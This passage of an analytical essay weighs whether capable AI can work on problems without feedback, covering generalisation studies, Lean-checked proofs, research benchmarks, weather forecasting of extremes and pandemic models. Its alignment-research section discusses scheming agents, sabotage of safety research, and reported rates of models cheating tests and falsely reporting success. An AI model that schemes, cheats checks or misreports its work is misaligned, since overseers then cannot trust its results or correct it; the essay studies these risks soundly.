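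A lack of feedback on hard problems would matter less if models could learn what they need from easy ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues (2024) adapted open models of up to 70 billion parameters using easy questions and tested them on hard ones, with questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. The models often did about as well as models adapted using hard questions. Easy examples could even be the better choice, because hard ones cost more to collect and their answer keys contain more mistakes.

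Later work was less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi et al., 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them. It found that training on either easy or hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty.

The findings may disagree partly because Hase and colleagues mostly measured difficulty by human standards, such as school grade. A college chemistry question may be hard for a person who hasn't taken the course but easy for a model whose training data included the textbook. Training on easy questions may then mainly teach the model how to present what it has already learned. When a question is hard for models themselves, there may be less hidden knowledge for training to bring out.

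All these questions had known answers, so the experiments tested models on difficult problems, not uncharted ones. For skill to carry over to uncharted work, it must transfer to new kinds of problems as well as harder ones. A model might learn to prove harder theorems by practising on easier ones and still learn nothing about which theorems are worth proving. METR's judgment tasks come closer to testing this than any question with an answer key, and so far models have done badly on them.

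### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues asked what kind of mistakes models make as they grow and as tasks become more complex. They put each question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes:

**error = bias² + variance**

**error-incoherence = variance / error**

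Error-incoherence is 0 when a model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 when its answers vary between attempts but are right on average.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is 100. A small model's answers average 110, with a variance of 25. Its squared bias is 100, so its error is 125 and its error-incoherence is 20%. A larger model's answers average 103, with a variance of 16. Its squared bias is 9, so its error is 25 and its error-incoherence is 64%. The larger model is more accurate and its answers are less scattered, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance. Higher error-incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes more mistakes or behaves more erratically.

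The multiple-choice tests need a version of this arithmetic that uses probabilities instead of distances, and Hägele and colleagues report that three such versions gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tests covered difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum.

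The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This doesn't seem to be only because models reason longer about harder questions, since error-incoherence was also substantially higher in longer attempts at the same question, although accuracy was about the same. The comparison doesn't show whether longer reasoning causes inconsistency or the reverse, because an attempt that goes off track may take longer to finish.

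To study the effect of model size, the researchers used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. This is direct evidence that better models make fewer mistakes on hard tasks. Accuracy rose more slowly on easy questions partly because a model that already gets 95% of them right can gain only five more percentage points.

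On easy questions, the errors that remained became more coherent as models grew. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence, and they expect capable AI on complex tasks to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents. The first conclusion fits their data, but the second goes well beyond it, because the models are small or old by current standards and none of the tests involved running anything like a factory. The frequency of accidents would also depend on the total number of errors, which fell.

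The split matters because repeating an attempt can reduce variance. Suppose a model chooses between two options and has an independent 60% chance of being right each time. Taking the majority answer from 11 attempts raises its accuracy to 75%. If it instead gets the same 60% of questions right every time, 11 attempts are no better than one. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were a mixture of these two cases. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced error-incoherence. This works for plans, calculations and drafts, which are easy to repeat, but not for actions that can't be repeated under the same conditions, such as enacting a government policy.

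All of the main tests relied on known correct answers, because bias is the distance between a model's typical answer and the correct one. On uncharted problems nobody knows the correct answer, so researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary but not how far off they are on average. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the answers differed from one another. If answers to uncharted questions become more consistent as models improve, the models may be getting closer to the truth or settling on the same mistake.

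## Frontier science, from checkable proofs to AI safety research

Scientists work on questions that nobody has answered, so they can't check their results against known answers. Fields differ in what they can use instead. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, and an experiment can show that an idea doesn't work, though it may need several repeats. Researchers who judge an AI system to be safe may have no comparable check, and may learn of a mistake only after the system has done harm. If capable AI can supply its own feedback, these differences should matter less as it improves.

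### Proofs that a program can check

In early December 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The four-dimensional sphere is a higher-dimensional version of the surface of a ball, which is a two-dimensional sphere. The conjecture said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, with no kinks in the correspondence in either direction. A counterexample is a space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly. Nobody could prove that a smooth match is impossible by trying every correspondence, so mathematicians usually find an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, and show that it differs between the space and the sphere.

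OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the standard axioms and skips no steps. The check covers the existence of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Mathematicians still have to examine the papers' other claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

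The papers reach the result by two routes, and the Lean proof follows only one of them. The other uses methods that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was excited by this but noted that the route had no Lean proof yet, adding, partly as a joke, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison immediately started a project to write one and invited readers to use their own AI systems to work on it.

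AI systems can already do some of this work. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated seven theorems from two recent papers into Lean, proving 258 intermediate and final results. People had found the original proofs with AI help. Here, AI capability does supply feedback, because one system turns an argument that another helped produce into a form that a simple program can check.

### What a failed proof costs

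A proof checker matters most when nearly every attempt fails. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at very hard problems and produces three correct proofs and 97 plausible but false ones. Lean rejects all 97 and needs only some computing time to do it. A human referee who spots 95% of false proofs would have to read all 100 and would accept about five false ones along with the three correct ones, so most of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

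Google DeepMind ran into a version of this problem when it used Aletheia, an AI agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, to search 700 conjectures listed as open. AI screened the results before human experts assessed them. Of 200 graded candidate solutions, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon*. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 in 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers that were already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four open problems on its own.

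Announcements of AI results rarely mention how many attempts failed, an omission that the mathematician Terence Tao criticised in a 2026 lecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore counts every attempt. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing questions posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models each had one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four models resolved none, so 338 of the 340 attempts failed.

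These failures did no harm beyond their cost, although a failure rate above 99% would be intolerable in most jobs. A separate program compared each submitted theorem with the original statement, rejected any extra assumptions and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. A false theorem could get through only if that software had a fault. Some of the failures may not have been mathematical mistakes, since a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

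The benchmark run of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture it resolved. By the delegation formula, the attempt makes sense for anyone who values a solution at more than $10,000, even with a 3% chance of success. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. The table combines these attempts with the original run.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
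| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 to $1,384 |
| No. 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

Repeated attempts helped with a few conjectures but not with most, much as they did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. Conjecture No. 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open.

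Other people have since solved more of the set. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The list includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Still, a quarter of these open problems, chosen for their difficulty, were solved in about three months.

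### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the person asking had in mind. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier test of an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One of the problems used the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of numbers up to some limit that belong to the set, as the limit grows. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians also use an upper density, based on the highest value it keeps approaching, and a lower density, based on the lowest. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, so two correct proofs gave opposite answers to what had looked like one question. The version with lower density is still open.

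For the new benchmark, Bloom reviewed all 18 statements that an AI pipeline had translated into Lean. One expert can review 18 statements, but reviewing the hundreds of results that AI companies now release at once would be slow. People also have to check whether a result is new. One Erdős problem credited to AI in January 2026 had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

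The least charted part of mathematics is deciding which questions to ask. Bloom calls his own selection "very personal and subjective", and Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures how well AI solves problems, not how well it finds them. No automatic check flags a poor choice of question, and mathematicians may take years to decide that a line of research led nowhere.

Proof-finding supports part of each position. As Juggins predicts, people gave the most capable models problems on which almost every attempt failed. But the proof checker stopped the false proofs, and many of the problems were soon solved, as the opposing position predicts. Proof-finding also fits the view that people mostly delegate what they can check. We can infer little from it about fields without a checker, because mathematicians and programmers spent years building Lean and its library before AI could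 make much use of them.

### Experiments with and without a score

Empirical researchers have to decide which experiment to run and how to interpret its result, which may be a fluke even if it looks promising. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to test these skills separately from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt at a task gets 40 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for training AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

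Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would need about ten hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 23 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Models' efficiency at reaching a given result has recently doubled every three months, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023 and hasn't sped up. Someone who counted only the efficiency gains would overestimate how quickly AI is extending what researchers can achieve.

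A side experiment on four of TasteVal's eight tasks is the paper's most informative evidence on whether capability can replace feedback. Normally a model can have its work scored during an attempt. In this experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the data behind them, and told the model only that its work would be scored at the end. The table gives efficiency relative to the best expert attempt, which counts as 1.

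| Model | Efficiency with scores | Efficiency without scores | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Without the scores, both models lost more than half their efficiency, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the scores throughout, so the last column of efficiencies understates how the models would compare with people who also lacked them. The newer model without scores was still nearly four times as efficient as the older one with them. In that comparison, greater capability more than made up for the missing feedback, but it didn't clearly reduce the loss from going without it.

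In almost every run without scores, the models also created their own feedback by building a test set to measure their progress. Opus 5.0 often chose public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide to the real ones. The opposing position relies on this kind of self-made feedback, and the stronger model seems to have used it more sensibly. But neither model could find out during the attempt whether its test set was any good.

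Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If a researcher tries ten useless changes, each with a 20% chance of appearing to help by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will appear to help. TasteVal's final test limits the damage from such mistakes, but in a field without one, a researcher might publish the lucky result and others might build on it.

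Better models can also reduce the number of experiments they need by predicting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same run. Some error is unavoidable because repeated experiments give slightly different scores. Models have closed about half the gap between that minimum error and the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last score. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. This is modest evidence that simulation can replace experience, and it comes from a setting where earlier results reveal a lot about later ones.

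The AI reviewer sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes, and gave them to the researcher ready-made. TasteVal therefore supports the opposing position for one kind of science, where the question is already chosen and experiments are quick. The experiment without scores suggests that the advantage shrinks when researchers have to work out what counts as progress.

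### Research on whether AI is safe

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the researchers themselves. Many people expect to hand much of this work to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI becomes more capable, people will have to defer to it on more and more decisions to stay competitive. This is the same pressure Juggins describes, and in alignment research it applies to some of the least charted problems.

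*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan for handing alignment research over to AI in stages. People first build an AI agent that can run alignment experiments, and they confirm that it isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. The agent then helps them study its more capable successor and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the successor isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, people deploy the successor and it helps to assess the next one, with AI doing a larger share of the research each time.

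Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could produce an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong, so people would deploy a dangerous system believing it was safe. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next system, but they set those possibilities aside.

Bowkis and colleagues start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, though people can still judge some of them reliably. For example, almost anybody can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An AI trained on flawed judgments learns the flaws too.

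Measuring alignment is one such task. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker systems, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about. A model might pass every honesty test because it is honest, or because the tests resemble its training. Even work that looks well defined requires such judgments. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret what it finds.

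Human experts also struggle with such judgments. When Baig and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, the researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% once the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team counted only strongly held preferences. The benchmark's 77% figure also excludes close calls. A commenter on the post by Baig and colleagues objected that the models could not discuss their answers in the same way, which makes the gap between people and models harder to interpret.

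Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on this benchmark, even though they were among the best models at general tasks. Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer, did better when it spent more effort on reasoning. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the results can't rank the models precisely, but they suggest that a model can be strong in programming and mathematics without having good judgment about research. By the delegation formula, experts' weak first impressions also lower the threshold for consulting an AI instead, whether or not the AI is reliable.

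### How sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion

An assessment can be wrong even if none of the papers behind it contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming but all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If that assumption is false, the evidence in all ten fails.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent has a 20% chance of being a schemer before anyone studies it. A trustworthy agent passes every test, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the ten tests are independent, an agent that passes all of them has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of being a schemer. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a schemer passes every test too. An agent that passes all ten then has about a 1 in 41 chance of being a schemer, which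 is about a hundred times higher.

Even a million passes on tests of the same kind would leave the chance at about 2.4%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption. To reduce that risk, researchers would have to test the assumption itself or find evidence that doesn't depend on it. Human research has this problem too, but people can often see that two teams have used the same method. Bowkis and colleagues expect many of the connections between AI-written papers to be less obvious.

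### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes in alignment, so the argument needs a reason to expect AI mistakes to be more dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues think the main difference is that training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of. The mistakes that remain after training are therefore the ones judges don't notice.

Suppose an AI system's reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes 70 of the noticeable ones and none of the others, so the total falls to 30. A reviewer who used to find 80 mistakes and now finds 10 might conclude that the work is eight times as reliable, but 20 mistakes still get past review, as before. If the system also writes five times as many reports, the number of mistakes that get past review rises from 20 to 100.

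AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to give the test away like that. The mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but reviewers may miss it because they learned what to look for from mistakes made by people.

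Copies of the same model share training data and ways of reasoning, so ten copies reviewing a paper are less independent than ten experts would be. There could also be more research than people have time to read. And some arguments about superhuman systems may depend on concepts that people can't understand, however carefully they read.

These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often any of them leads to an undetected mistake. They do cite current failures on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those figures show that AI work can look better than it is when a task is too hard. They are weaker evidence about honest mistakes, because cheating is not an honest mistake and people evidently caught these cases. AI reviewers might also notice mistakes that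 people miss, which would reduce the number that go undetected.

### Whether later work would catch the mistake

Science has often recovered from scientists' bad judgment. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect it in an 1887 experiment, and Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary in 1905. Physicists were wrong for decades, but experiments could eventually correct them. Psychology has corrected its mistakes less reliably because its hypotheses are harder to test.

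Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this process. If an assessment is too optimistic, people may deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake, and the harm might be irreversible. Agents would therefore have to get the hard judgments right the first time.

This applies most strongly to the decision to deploy. Researchers can still correct much of the work behind that decision many times, since a flawed honesty test or a mistaken interpretation does no damage until somebody relies on it. They can also test their methods on weaker systems, where failures are easier to see and less dangerous. But a method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones, which is the mismatch of settings that Hogarth and colleagues describe.

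### Two ways to supply the missing feedback

One remedy is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to those they can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn enough about honesty to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Confirming that the skill has carried over also requires judging the new tests, which was the original problem. One way round this, for which they cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is to learn enough about how AI systems generalise to predict when a skill will carry over. Researchers could learn much of this through ordinary experiments with known outcomes.

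The other remedy is to help people judge better, which researchers call scalable oversight. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person rules on the point where they disagree. If an argument has a thousand steps and the opponent finds a flaw in one, the person has to check only that step. This works well for an argument that fails when any step fails, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence. A person could judge each piece fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion by treating related pieces as independent. Some pieces would also need expert judgment, and experts might disagree about them.

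Researchers can test both remedies on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking non-specialists to judge tasks that normally only specialists can judge, and measuring how much AI assistance improves their verdicts. They also suggest using research completed after a model's training cutoff. Good results would chart part of the problem, but people would still have to decide whether those results applied to AI systems more capable than any human expert.

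### Whether mistakes shrink or accumulate

Redwood Research is more hopeful about what happens after a good start. Its post also sets scheming aside for most of the discussion, and recommends deferring to AI systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for the work, because people can oversee weaker systems more easily. If those systems are good enough, even if imperfect, they will improve the judgment and alignment of their successors, which will do the same in turn. People can compensate for the early systems' weaknesses, for example by making the strategic decisions themselves. Given a good start and around a month's lead over outside threats, the author puts the chance of AI managing the risks from there at perhaps more than 90%.

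That estimate leaves out the difficulty of getting a good start, and the author warns that a rushed handover would carry huge risks. The author also agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that people can't effectively check this kind of work, and differs from them mainly on whether each generation of AI would remove hidden mistakes faster than it added new ones.

Suppose the first generation's work contains 100 hidden mistakes. If each later generation corrects half of the mistakes it inherits and adds 10 of its own, the number falls to 60, then 40, and settles at 20. If each corrects only a tenth and adds 20, the number rises to 110, then 119, and approaches 200. A more capable generation might correct more mistakes and add fewer, but it would also study a more capable successor, so it would face harder problems and have more ways to be wrong.

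Of the three fields, safety research most strongly supports the view that mistakes will remain common. This support is mostly argument, and the few measurements concern judgments about proposals, not complete safety assessments. Safety research is also the field where people might delegate uncharted work knowing they can't check it. A company that fears its rivals will probably feel it has to decide whether to release its next model, whereas a mathematician can leave a conjecture open for another year with little harm.

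## Crisis response and unprecedented policy

When a hurricane approaches, officials have days to decide whether to evacuate, and they can't rerun the decision to see whether the other choice would have worked better. Weather is still the best-measured kind of crisis, because forecasters soon learn how each forecast turned out. Researchers can therefore test how well AI performs when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data.

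### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere that apply to record storms as much as to mild ones. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather, and patterns that held for ordinary storms might not hold for extreme ones.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by leaving strong storms out of the training data for FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The researchers trained several versions on weather from 1979 to 2015, then tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

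| Left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good |
| All data with storms of Category 3 or above | Far too weak |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin only | Some skill in that basin |

The version trained without strong storms didn't learn from weak ones how strong ones behave. When a forecast began with a cyclone already more intense than any in its training data, the model predicted that the cyclone would weaken. Yet its forecasts of ordinary weather were as accurate as those of the other versions, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

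The result for single basins is more encouraging. A version trained without the Western Pacific's strong storms could still predict many of them, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 storms tested there, it did about as well as the version trained on the full dataset. Powerful storms from outside the tropics didn't help in the same way. They can have equally low central pressure, but different physical processes drive them.

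A real disaster later provided a similar test. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, although the most in the models' training data for that area was 33. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. To find out why, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 millimetres (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, 2026). Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30. GraphCast had evidently relied on heavier storms elsewhere rather than extrapolating from lighter rain in Dubai. The researchers call this translocation.

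The opposing position relies on this transfer mechanism, which matters a good deal in a crisis because a flood may be unprecedented for the officials who face it but familiar to people on another continent. Translocation doesn't help with an event that is more extreme than anything similar anywhere. GraphCast also made large errors on less extreme events. For the five heaviest comparable storms in its test period, each with over 90 millimetres of rain, it predicted between 30 and 60 millimetres, although its training data included a storm with 126. Part of the shortfall arose because it tended to smooth out small, intense features, which better training methods may correct.

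### Record heat and the trouble with averages

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the main high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It used local records for each calendar month, giving over 160,000 instances of record heat in 2020 alone. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if something capped their predictions.

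These AI models each gave a single forecast and were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 41°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 43°C and an 80% chance of reaching 38°C. A model trained this way should predict the average, 39°C, but if the record falls, its forecast will be four degrees too low. Anyone who examines only the days when records fell will conclude that the model can't predict extremes. HRES computes one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it will sometimes predict 43°C.

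Newer AI models avoid this problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts from which users can estimate the chance of each outcome. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar difficulties with records, since they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 suggest otherwise, at least for temperature. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with between 9% and 21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to a similar level, though the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes.

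The other study, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), tested four AI ensembles and found they scored better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold in nearly every comparison. Results for wind were mixed, and one AI model did worse throughout. But in forecasts made two days ahead, about 99% of one AI model's advantage on heat records came from giving lower probabilities to records that did not occur, and it was barely better on those that did.

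The studies seem to differ on how well that AI model, WeatherNext 2, predicts the records that are actually set, probably because they scored it against different reconstructions of the actual weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues rechecked the older models on 2020 data, switching between these reconstructions reversed which model had the smaller temperature errors. Wessel and colleagues found that measurements from weather stations supported their results. Still, if experts can disagree about past temperatures, they will find it much harder to score advice on a crisis that no instruments can measure.

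### From a better forecast to a decision

AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have improved just as unevenly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI ensemble located the storm better than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. The AI ensemble still tended to underestimate peak winds.

Google's WeatherNext Cyclones largely overcame that weakness by training on expert records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as general weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based ensemble. Its three-day wind forecasts were also more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. This is a strong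 example of accumulation, since people had spent decades compiling the storm records. It doesn't overturn the FourCastNet result, because the strongest storms weren't withheld from WeatherNext Cyclones' training data.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using the model's output in 2025, alongside other models, and they still write the official forecast. Alet and colleagues estimate that adding the AI model to the average of models the forecasters already consult would reduce errors in a storm's predicted path by 28%. The combination works well partly because the AI model and the physics-based models tend to make different errors.

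Even with a better forecast, people still have to decide how to act, and a good decision can look like a mistake. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a storm hit. The town should evacuate whenever the chance of a hit is above 1%. If the chance is just over 1%, about 99 in 100 evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary, so counting each of those as an error would make a sensible policy look bad. The delegation threshold for harmful inaction follows the same reasoning.

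Detecting small risks also requires many forecasts. If a town has a 1% chance of being hit, an ensemble of 50 forecasts will include no hit about 60% of the time, and officials may conclude that the town is safe. WeatherNext Cyclones is fast enough to produce 1,000 forecasts, at least one of which would almost certainly show a hit. AI can therefore reveal an unlikely danger in time for people to act, provided the model represents that danger correctly.

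### The first months of a new disease

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors had no past cases of the disease and no good data on the current ones. Researchers quickly built hundreds of models to diagnose patients or predict who would become seriously ill. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed such models for the *BMJ*, updating their review as new ones appeared. By early 2021 they had assessed 232 and judged only two promising enough for further testing. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on using AI to read chest scans and found none of the models fit for clinical use.

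Many of the mistakes were well known to statisticians. Researchers tested models on patients too similar to those in the training data, or left out patients whose outcomes they didn't yet know. Some compared scans of adults with Covid-19 with scans of young children who didn't have it, so a model could score well by telling adults from children, which would be useless at a hospital where all the patients were adults. This kind of mismatch between the setting where a model learns and the setting where it is used makes a learning environment wicked.

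The 4C Mortality Score, one of the two promising models, was developed quickly because British researchers had prepared for an outbreak without knowing which disease would cause it. Years earlier, they had written a plan for collecting data on patients, and they activated it early in 2020. By September they had published a simple score for predicting deaths, based on about 35,000 patients and tested on another 22,000.

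Researchers have since tightened the standards for medical AI. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what they should report about a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether a model's results are likely to be biased. Neither can supply data in the first weeks of an outbreak. The pandemic models were also narrow and far less capable than current AI systems, which could catch many of these errors by reading the code and data. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what AI would get wrong in the next pandemic, but better evidence that people will rush out tools for an uncharted problem before they can check them.

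### Why policy teaches so little

A novel policy usually provides even less feedback than a new disease. Suppose a country becomes the first to require a licence for a new technology. Ten years later it has had few accidents, but it also has fewer companies in the field than its neighbours. Nobody can observe the same country without the law, so supporters can credit it with preventing accidents while opponents say there would have been few anyway. Other events, such as a recession, will also have affected the result. Even if everyone agreed on the law's effects, they might disagree about whether the safety was worth the lost business.

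With so few outcomes, it takes a long time to tell good advice from bad. Suppose a good adviser's policies succeed 80% of the time and a poor one's 50%, and a government initially thinks an AI adviser is equally likely to be either. One success raises the chance that the adviser is good only to 62%. Ten successes in a row would raise it to 99%, but a government may not face ten comparable decisions in a generation, and the AI company will have replaced the system many times by then.

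Governments can sometimes introduce a policy in a way that makes its effects easier to measure. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in its public health insurance programme, so it held a lottery. Researchers compared winners with losers and learned far more about the effects of insurance than they could have from an ordinary expansion. AI could make such trials easier to design and analyse. But some decisions, such as whether to join a war, can't be randomised, and a law that applies to everyone leaves no comparison group.

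### Forecasting the news and choosing a policy

AI systems have become good at forecasting real events. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly runs a tournament between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20. People still had a slight edge individually, as four of the ten professionals scored higher than every AI program.

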